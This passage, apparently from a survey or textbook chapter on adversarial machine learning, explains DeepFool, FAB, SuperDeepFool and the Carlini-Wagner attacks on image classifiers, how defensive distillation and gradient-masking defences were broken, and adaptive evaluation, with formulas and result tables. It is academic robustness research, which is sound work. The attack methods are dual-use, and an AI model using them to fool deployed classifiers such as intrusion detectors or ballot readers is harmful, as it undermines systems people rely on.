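If the logits are linear, DeepFool finds the exact minimum perturbation. The inputs classified as *a* then form a region with flat sides, one for each rival class that borders it, and the attacker projects onto the nearest side. For a deep network, the flat-sided region is only an approximation. The attacker recomputes it at every step, and the nearest rival class may change from one step to the next.

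DeepFool needs a gradient for every class to compute the distances, which means 1,000 gradients for ImageNet. The CleverHans version lets the user limit the number of rival classes. An attacker can also choose a single rival class in advance, which makes the attack targeted. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes this variant, in which every step moves toward the boundary with the target class.

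The step size also depends on which outputs the attacker uses. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), the algorithm takes class probabilities instead of logits. The boundary is the same, but softmax flattens out when the model is confident, which makes the gradient small and the estimated distance too large. For the small classifier at (1, 0), the logits give the correct distance of 0.6, while the probabilities give 2.0. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so it would keep this oversized step.

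### Other norms and the limits of the pixel range

For other Lp norms, the distance is gapₖ / ‖wₖ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the attacker distributes the step among the pixels as in the general formula for the fast gradient step. Under L∞, the distance is gapₖ / ‖wₖ‖₁, and each pixel moves by that amount in the direction of the sign of its weight in wₖ. On the small classifier, this distance is 1/7, or about 0.143, which is the budget at which the fast gradient sign method begins to succeed. For a linear two-class model, L∞ DeepFool is the fast gradient sign method with the smallest budget that works.

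None of these formulas keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that DeepFool ignores these limits when it projects and clips the result afterwards. Clipping can undo the attack, as the small classifier shows at (1, 1), where f = −1 and the L2 projection is (1.12, 0.84). Clipping the first value to 1 gives f = 3 − 3.36 = −0.36, so the label is still negative. The nearest valid point on the boundary is (1, 0.75), at a distance of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the unclipped projection. DeepFool would approach this point over several more steps, whereas a projection that accounts for the limits finds it in one.

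### The robustness measure

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the robustness of a network as the average of

‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

over the data, where r(x) is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x. In practice they use DeepFool's perturbation and average over a test set. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet the result was 0.0019, which means that a perturbation about one five-hundredth of the length of the image was typically enough.

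Dividing by the length of the input makes the measure easier to compare between datasets, but also makes it depend on brightness. The points (0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0.5) are both 0.2 from the small classifier's boundary, but the measure is 0.32 for the first and 0.18 for the second, because the second is further from black. Preprocessing that shifts the pixel values also changes the measure.

Like any minimum-distance attack, DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the true robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that a loose estimate could lead researchers to the wrong conclusions. To illustrate this with adversarial training, they trained four networks for five extra epochs on perturbed images only. With DeepFool's images, robustness rose by about 50% on MNIST and 40% on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. With fast gradient sign images, it sometimes fell. One MNIST network's error on clean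 digits went from 1% to 0.8% after training on DeepFool's images, and to 4.4% after training on fast gradient sign images.

They suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large, since they had set ε high enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Perturbations of that size can turn one digit into another, and the network then trains on wrong labels. To check, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training, and robustness fell. That supports their explanation, but they measured robustness with DeepFool, the same attack they had used to make the training images. As with the fast gradient sign method, a different attack might have shown a smaller improvement.

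DeepFool's estimates later proved loose enough to mislead. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.40 without pooling and 0.90 with it, so pooling seemed to make the network more than twice as robust. Their more accurate attack gave medians of 0.16 without pooling and 0.21 with it, which means pooling did help, but much less than DeepFool's estimates implied.

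### Why the perturbation is too long

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm is greedy and might not find the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest route from the current point to the approximate boundary, but the steps together may not be the shortest route from the original input. From experience, they believed the result was usually close to the smallest perturbation.

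No fast attack is guaranteed to find the exact minimum perturbation. Croce and Hein note that finding it is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, meaning that no known method does so efficiently in general. Exact methods exist for ReLU networks but take too long on large ones.

An exact minimum has two properties that an attacker can check. It ends on the boundary, because otherwise a shorter perturbation in the same direction would also work. And it meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise the attacker could slide along the boundary to a closer point. DeepFool can violate both, even in two dimensions. Let

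f(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂

and start at (0.5, 0), where f = 0.75 and the gradient is (−1, −1). The first step is (0.375, 0.375), with length 0.530. It leads to (0.875, 0.375), where f = −0.14. The label has changed, so the attack stops, but the step has gone well past the boundary. Backing up along the same line until f = 0 reduces the length to 0.457. The nearest boundary point lies in a slightly different direction, at a distance of 0.442. DeepFool's perturbation is therefore 20% too long, even before the factor of 1.02, and most of the excess comes from overshooting.

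Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found both faults in real networks. On four CIFAR-10 networks, searching backwards along DeepFool's perturbations for the boundary shortened them by 15 to 19%. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the altered image. The cosine should be 1 at a true minimum, but it was 0.89 for LeNet (a small early network), 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for the larger WRN-28-10. Overshooting may explain some of the misalignment, since they measured the gradient at the altered image rather than on the boundary.

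### Successors that stay close to the original input

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, uses the same tangent approximation as DeepFool but pulls each step back toward the original input. At each step, it projects both the current point and the original input onto the approximate boundary, then takes a weighted average of the two projections as the next point. The weight on the original input's projection is larger when the current point is far from the boundary, but Croce and Hein capped it at 0.1 or less. Both projections stay within the pixel limits.

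When the label changes, the attacker saves the result if it is the closest so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input, and continues from there. This makes the search follow the boundary towards the original input. A final short search along the line to the original input removes any overshoot. The attacker can also restart from random points nearby.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and three networks for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. They measured robust accuracy at five budgets per network and averaged the results, so a lower average means a stronger attack.

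| Data and norm | DeepFool | FAB, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L∞ | 58.8% | 46.2% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L2 | 56.1% | 36.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L∞ | 35.6% | 27.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L2 | 45.7% | 33.2% |

DeepFool sometimes did much worse than its averages suggest. In one L2 case, robust accuracy measured with DeepFool was 91 points higher than with the best attack, so a network that looked robust was almost defenceless. FAB takes much longer than DeepFool, and some of its advantage comes from the extra computation. But when Croce and Hein added FAB's features to DeepFool one at a time on an MNIST network, the weighted average helped even without restarts or the backward step. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under both norms.

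Like DeepFool, FAB isn't affected by the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a million doesn't change the labels, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which stalls attacks that follow the loss. In DeepFool and FAB, the gap and the gradient grow by the same factor, which cancels out. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the defence had 90.2% accuracy against PGD. This fell to 2.5% after they divided the logits by a million and increased the step size. Against FAB, accuracy was 0.3% without any adjustment.

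SuperDeepFool is a simpler repair. The attacker runs DeepFool until the label changes, at a point x̃, and computes the gradient difference w there. The attacker then keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w:

x = x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀) · w / ‖w‖₂²] · w

where x₀ is the original input. If x has its old label back, the attacker runs DeepFool again from x, and so on. A final search backwards along the perturbation removes the overshoot. If x̃ is exactly on the boundary, the formula projects the original input onto the tangent plane there. That is the same projection to which FAB gives a weight of at most 0.1 (setting aside the pixel limits), but here it replaces the current point completely.

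In the two-dimensional example, the projection moves DeepFool's endpoint from (0.875, 0.375) to (0.944, 0.254) and shortens the perturbation from 0.530 to 0.512. The backward search then shortens it to 0.442, which is the true minimum to three decimal places.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report the following median L2 lengths, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets:

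| Network | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for robustness | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool cut the perturbation by 41 to 74% using at most about twice as many gradients. The improvement over FAB was mostly in speed, except on the MNIST network. On that network, an attack called ALMA did slightly better than SuperDeepFool, at 1.26, but needed 1,000 gradients.

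These are the inventors' own figures, and Cinà and colleagues warn that papers tend to show each new attack beating earlier ones under different set-ups and amounts of computation. Some of the DeepFool figures are also hard to reconcile, since the table gives 0.26 for the standard CIFAR-10 network but the experiment with the backward search gives 0.19 for a standard network of the same design. Even at 0.19, SuperDeepFool's perturbation would be about half as long as DeepFool's, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

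SuperDeepFool doesn't guarantee the minimum either. Its inventors prove that the DeepFool steps and the projection can each converge, but not that the combination does. The cosine at the altered image rose to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, still some way from 1. A targeted version succeeded on 98.2% of the images.

*Walking on the Edge*, by Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), presents a similar attack that reaches the boundary quickly and then reduces the perturbation while moving along it.

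### DeepFool in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who want the smallest perturbation now mostly use attacks other than DeepFool. The evaluation that Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026 uses seven minimum-distance attacks, and none of them is DeepFool, FAB or SuperDeepFool. One of the seven, a minimum-distance version of PGD that Scionis and colleagues developed, does use DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. It sets the initial budget from that estimate, then shrinks the budget after each success and expands it after each failure. FAB is still one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

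DeepFool is still useful where a quick step towards the boundary is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors used it to build the first universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* uses it with the original 2% overshoot to push images towards the boundary, which distorts estimates of how much a model has memorised particular training examples.

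Longari et al. adapted DeepFool to car intrusion detectors that have no class scores. These detectors reconstruct the incoming data and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. DeepFool can use the error minus the threshold as f, since this difference is zero at the boundary. The attacker also has to adjust each result so that it remains a valid message. This adjustment can prevent convergence, so Longari et al. tried several overshoot factors.

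*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes running DeepFool on an adversarial example once a detector has flagged it, and taking the new label as the corrected one. This should work well against attacks that barely cross the boundary. On the small classifier, the adversarial example DeepFool produces with the 2% overshoot has f = −0.02 and lies 0.004 from the boundary, and a second run returns it to the correct label. An attack that moves the input deeper into the wrong class may leave it closer to a third class than to the correct one, and DeepFool would then give another wrong label.

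*MiniFool* (2025) also seeks a small perturbation, but replaces DeepFool's linear steps with a general-purpose minimiser. It is designed for scientific measurements, where some values are more certain than others. The attacker divides each change by the measurement's uncertainty, so a large change to a noisy value can count for less than a small change to a precise one. Scaling all the uncertainties by a common factor shows how much measurement error would change the classification. The attack is slower than many others, and when the uncertainties are unknown, the factor gives only a relative score.

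## The Carlini-Wagner attacks: trading distance against misclassification

DeepFool handles the label constraint by treating the network as linear. Carlini and Wagner instead used an earlier approach from Szegedy et al., which leaves the network as it is and moves the constraint into the objective. They worked out which version of that objective a gradient-based optimiser can handle, and built three targeted attacks on it, one each for L2, L0 and L∞.

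### From a constraint to a penalty

The attacker wants the smallest δ for which C(x + δ) = t, where t is the target class. Since the label has no useful gradient, the attacker replaces it with a continuous function h that is zero or less exactly when the network assigns the label t. (Carlini and Wagner call this function f, which already stands for the score of the small classifier.) The constraint becomes h(x + δ) ≤ 0, and the attacker can move it into the objective:

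minimise ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ)

Unlike the constant in the L-BFGS attack, the constant c > 0 multiplies the penalty for failing, so a large value favours success.

The function that Carlini and Wagner settled on compares logits:

h(x′) = max{ (largest Zᵢ(x′) among the classes i ≠ t) − Zₜ(x′), 0 }

The function h measures how far the target class's score falls below the highest score among the other classes. Once the target's score reaches that level, h is zero and only the distance is left to reduce. The L2 attack squares the distance, which makes this term smooth at δ = 0.

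On the small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (0.6, 0.2), the target is "negative" and the logit gap is f itself. The problem is to minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(1 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, 0)

For a given length d, the most effective perturbation is d · (−0.6, 0.8), which lowers f to 1 − 5d. Until f reaches zero, the objective is d² + c(1 − 5d), and its minimum is at d = 2.5c.

| c | Best δ | Length | f | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
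| 0.02 | (−0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.75 | positive |
| 0.04 | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | 0.5 | positive |
| 0.08 | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0 | negative |
| 1 | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0 | negative |

The attack fails for every c below 0.08. At 0.08 and above, the minimiser stays at (−0.12, 0.16), the same perturbation that DeepFool gives, because moving further adds distance without lowering the penalty.

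Even if every c above the threshold gives the same minimiser, it is useful to look for the smallest one because c affects the path the optimiser takes. At c = 1, the gradient of the penalty has length 5, while the gradient of the squared distance never exceeds 0.4 on the way to the boundary. The optimiser's first steps therefore go where h falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. This is harmless on a linear classifier, but in a deep network it can lead to a distant part of the boundary.

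Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They therefore used a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases the resulting distance was within 5% of what the best c would have given, and in 98% it was within 30%.

An attacker who wants more than a tie can replace the 0 in h with −κ, where κ (kappa) is a margin in logits. With κ = 0.5 on the small classifier, the penalty keeps falling until f = −0.5. The perturbation becomes (−0.18, 0.24), its length grows from 0.2 to 0.3, and c must be at least 0.12 to reach the full margin. The probability of the negative class rises from 0.5 to 0.62. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they want the closest adversarial example, and raise it when they want one that a different network also misclassifies.

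### Which function to use for h

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 optimiser steps per value. They ran that many steps for completeness, since 1,000 usually came within 5% of the final result. The table gives average L2 distances for five of the seven, with success rates in brackets.

| h based on | Random target | Hardest target |
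|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Gap between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The averages cover successful attacks only, so the short distances in the second and third rows come from the easy cases.

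The trouble with probabilities is that they change at very uneven rates. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. With two classes and a logit gap of 10, the target's probability is 0.000045, and it rises at a rate of only 0.000045 per unit of gap closed. At a tie the rate is 0.25, about 5,500 times as high, whereas the logit gap falls at the same rate throughout.

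No single c works at both ends of such a curve, because a value large enough to start the search gives distance almost no weight later, when the gradient has grown. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. For the objective based on 0.5 minus the target's probability, the average c was about a million.

Carlini and Wagner say that cross-entropy has the same problem, but this is true only of the cross-entropy for the correct label, whose gradient is tiny while the network is confident and grows as the attack proceeds. For the target label, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit gap is close to 1 at the start and 0.5 at a tie. The formula in the paper uses the target label, but its sign and the accompanying definition fit the correct label, so it is unclear which loss they tested. They also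 call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, but in their results it always found an adversarial example, at distances 25 to 29% longer than those of the logit gap, whereas the objectives based on probabilities often found none.

Another drawback of cross-entropy for the target is that it keeps rewarding confidence after the label has changed. On the small classifier, the attack first succeeds at c = 0.16 with the usual length of 0.2, but at c = 1 the best perturbation has length 0.485. The attacker therefore has to choose c precisely, while any c above the threshold works with the logit gap. But a careful search for c seems to make up for this. The smoothed logit gap has no cut-off either (with two classes it equals the target's cross-entropy minus a constant), and it came within 3% of the plain gap.

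### The L2 attack in practice

Unlike box-constrained L-BFGS, most optimisers cannot by themselves keep the pixels between 0 and 1. One option is to clip the image after every step. This can disrupt an optimiser that relies on earlier steps, because the information it has stored no longer matches the clipped image. Another option is to leave the pixels free and clip them only inside h. A pixel far above 1 then has no effect on h, so its partial derivative is zero and the gradient does not show that lowering it would help.

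Carlini and Wagner chose a change of variables instead. The attacker optimises a new variable wᵢ for each pixel and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1 for every w, so every pixel is valid. The small classifier's input (0.6, 0.2) corresponds to w = (0.203, −0.693), and the attack ends at w = (−0.040, −0.288), which corresponds to the input (0.48, 0.36). A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range slightly. The curve also flattens towards both ends, so nearly black and nearly white pixels change slowly as w changes.

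Clipping after each step gave closer adversarial examples than the change of variables. With the logit gap and random targets, the average distance was 3.41 for clipping after each step, 3.47 for the change of variables and 4.11 for clipping inside h. But the change of variables lets the attacker use any optimiser without modification. Carlini and Wagner use Adam, which scales each variable's step using running averages of its past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer.

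Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, where every small movement makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The attacker therefore repeats the search from several random points around the original image, none farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

Finally, the attacker has to round each pixel to a whole number on the 0-to-255 scale. The small classifier's adversarial example is (122.4, 91.8) on that scale, which rounds to (122, 92). Its score is (366 − 368)/255, just below zero, so it is still misclassified. If the first value had rounded up to 123, the score would have been 1/255 and the label positive again. Rounding rarely undoes a fast gradient sign perturbation of 0.1, but it can undo one that barely crosses the boundary. When it does, Carlini and Wagner search nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value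 at a time. In their experiments, this always restored the adversarial example.

### The L0 attack

Slightly reducing the perturbation to a changed pixel doesn't affect the L0 norm, so the norm's gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it to determine which pixels to leave unmodified.

Carlini and Wagner use the L2 attack to decide this by elimination:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change. At the start, this means all of them.
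2. Compute the gradient of h at the adversarial example and multiply each pixel's entry by that pixel's change. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributed to lowering h.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

(As printed, their rule for choosing the pixel has the wrong sign and would freeze the most useful one.)

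On the small classifier, the L2 attack gives (−0.12, 0.16). The gradient of h is (3, −4), so multiplying each change by its gradient component gives −0.36 and −0.64. The first input contributed less, so the attacker freezes it. The L2 attack on the second input alone then gives (0, 0.25), which changes one input instead of two but has an L2 length of 0.25 instead of 0.2. Freezing the second input too would leave nothing to change, so the search ends.

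The size of a pixel's change alone is a poor guide to how important the pixel is. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change, without weighting the change by the gradient, the final perturbations altered 1.5 times as many pixels. To save time, they start each round from the previous round's solution. They first set c to about 0.0001 and double it until the attack succeeds, giving up if c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰.

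The attacker stops eliminating pixels when the next one cannot be dropped, but a different order of elimination might have led to a smaller final set. Freezing pixels limits which ones the attacker can modify, although every round still uses the whole image to compute gradients.

### The L∞ attack

The L∞ norm has a gradient at most points, but it is nonzero only for the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the norm penalises only the first. The next step of gradient descent shrinks the first change and may let the second grow past it, and the step after that does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent gets stuck in this back-and-forth and produces very poor results.

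Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · h(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

(The printed formula omits the absolute value, so it would not penalize large negative changes.) The threshold τ starts at 1. If every change in the solution is below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and solves again, starting from the previous solution. Otherwise the search ends. Because the penalty applies to all the large changes at once, shrinking one no longer lets another grow.

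The smallest L∞ perturbation that flips the small classifier is 1/7, or about 0.143. A solution still exists after eighteen reductions, when τ is 0.150, but not after the nineteenth, when τ is 0.135. The largest change in the attack's final perturbation is therefore between 0.143 and 0.150. Because each threshold is 10% below the last, even a perfect search can overshoot the minimum by up to 11%.

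### Defensive distillation

The case study for the new attacks was defensive distillation, which in 2016 was one of the few defences with strong reported results. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a technique for training a small network to imitate a large one. It relies on a temperature T, which divides the logits inside the softmax:

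Fᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the true labels, at the same temperature.
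4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

Papernot and colleagues argued that this makes the network less sensitive to its input. For fixed logits, a higher temperature does shrink the gradients of the probabilities. They expected the lower sensitivity to remain in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, but called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an L0 attack that repeatedly picks the pixels that most help the target class and sets them to an extreme value. They allowed it to alter up to 112 pixels. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and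 McDaniel, 2016) then reported a similar drop for the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, from 88.03% to under 1.5% on MNIST.

In the original distillation experiments at T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. But they used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so limited numerical precision may have contributed to the result.

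### Why the gradients vanished

Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times as large. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

Multiplying the small classifier's weights by 100 has the same effect. The score becomes 300x₁ − 400x₂, which is 100 at (0.6, 0.2). The boundary has not moved, so the closest adversarial example is still 0.2 away. But the probability of the wrong class is now e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the right class rounds to exactly 1 and the loss rounds to 0, and the gradient of the loss is zero or close to it. When the gradient is zero, so is its sign, and the fast gradient sign method returns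 the original input.

The difference barely affects an attack that uses the logit gap. The gap and its gradient have both grown by a factor of 100, so the smallest working c falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, but the solution is still (−0.12, 0.16).

Carlini and Wagner found why the earlier attacks had failed against distillation. L-BFGS stopped because its gradient was zero, and it worked again when they replaced cross-entropy with the logit gap. JSMA failed for the same reason when Papernot and colleagues tested distillation, because they computed its gradients from the probabilities instead of the logits used in the original attack.

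The logit version of JSMA also failed, but for a different reason. It treats changes to all the logits as equally important. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class is very unlikely to become the prediction. Larger logits make this mistake more damaging. Carlini and Wagner also list DeepFool among the failures, which makes sense for a version that uses probabilities, but with logits the scale cancels out of DeepFool's step.

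Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax restores the gradients that the fast gradient sign method uses. Distilled networks still resisted the attack, however, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### How the defence fell

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke the defence with a modified JSMA. They divided the logits by T, took gradients of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so by these measures the defended network was slightly easier to fool. They note that the comparison is not quite fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

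Their three new attacks then succeeded on every image, under every norm, at T = 100. These are the average distances for random targets:

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner do not explain why the standard MNIST distance of 1.76 is about half the 3.47 from the test of objectives. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That fairly describes the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by around 80%. The perturbations were still very small, and distillation, which was claimed to stop 95% of attacks, stopped none.

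Raising the temperature did not move adversarial examples further from the original inputs either. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. JSMA's success rate still fell from 91% to 0.5% over the same range, as the original experiments had found.

They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by attacking an ordinary network with a large margin κ and trying the resulting examples on the distilled one. Nearly all such examples transferred between two ordinary networks once κ reached about 20, but κ had to be 40 when the target was distilled. This is a useful test for any defence that blocks gradients, since it doesn't need the defended network's gradients.

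The creators of distillation tried to repair it with a later version that addressed the numerical problems, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*.

### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation was an early case of a common problem called gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist near an input but the network's gradients don't lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking caused by the defence's own design. They examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly.

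They distinguish three kinds:

| Gradients | What goes wrong | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A non-differentiable step or a numerical fault makes the gradient missing or wrong | Runs the defence as usual but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute |
| Stochastic | Random choices at test time make every gradient different | Averages the gradient over many random draws |
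| Vanishing or exploding | A very long computation makes the gradient useless | Rewrites the input in variables that avoid the long computation |

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through a smooth version of the encoding, which reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%. The combination did worse because its network had trained against an attack that the encoding had already weakened.

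The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, Madry et al.'s PGD training, kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- a single-step attack beats a repeated one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
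- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each describes a result that would be impossible if the white-box attack were working properly. With no limit on the perturbation, for example, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) saw that sign in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, when they attacked networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. None of the networks had a defence, yet standard attacks left three of them with some robust accuracy even when the perturbation was unlimited. As in distillation, the cause was numerical instability that turned gradients into zeros. The researchers fixed it with a loss based on differences between logits, which they describe as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's.

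The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence about obfuscated gradients than their presence. Athalye and colleagues had said that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object to this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), particularly for defences that add random noise to the network. The practice continues in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which checks its defence against the 2018 guidelines to rule out obfuscated gradients.

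### Adaptive attacks

The alternative to a checklist is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still circumvented thirteen defences from major conferences using existing techniques. Most of these defences had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests, but many of the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

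Tramèr and colleagues, like Carlini and Wagner, put much of their work into the objective. They ask for a loss that is easy to optimise and consistent, meaning that a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Some of the failed evaluations had used a loss that even a perfect optimiser might have optimised without finding an adversarial example. The logit gap avoids this problem on an ordinary classifier, because it reaches zero only when the target's logit is at least as high as every other class's. A defence that adds a detector or a second network needs a different objective, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the choice.

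A recent defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere supports them. It combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It had done well against AutoAttack, and perturbations against it looked like the target class, which people often take as a sign of real robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, adding one technique at a time:

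| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attacking a version that averages the predictions, then transferring | 32.6% |
| Averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and Carlini and Wagner's logit loss | 11.3% |

Removing the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions improved the attack most, because that rule masked the gradients. One of the defence's inventors found a bug in the first version of this evaluation that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack now saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

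*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against attacks that used a substitute's, which is the usual pattern of masking. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, kept much of its accuracy against both. Its true gradients usually gave the strongest attack or came close, so masking alone does not explain its robustness. But at the larger budget of 16/255, a substitute's gradients sometimes worked better, which suggests that some masking returns when the perturbation is large.

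## The three attacks compared

The fast gradient sign method is a maximum-loss attack, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks are minimum-distance attacks. The results of published comparisons therefore depend heavily on which of these two problems the researchers used to score the attacks.

| | Fast gradient sign method | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Maximum loss | Minimum distance | Minimum distance |
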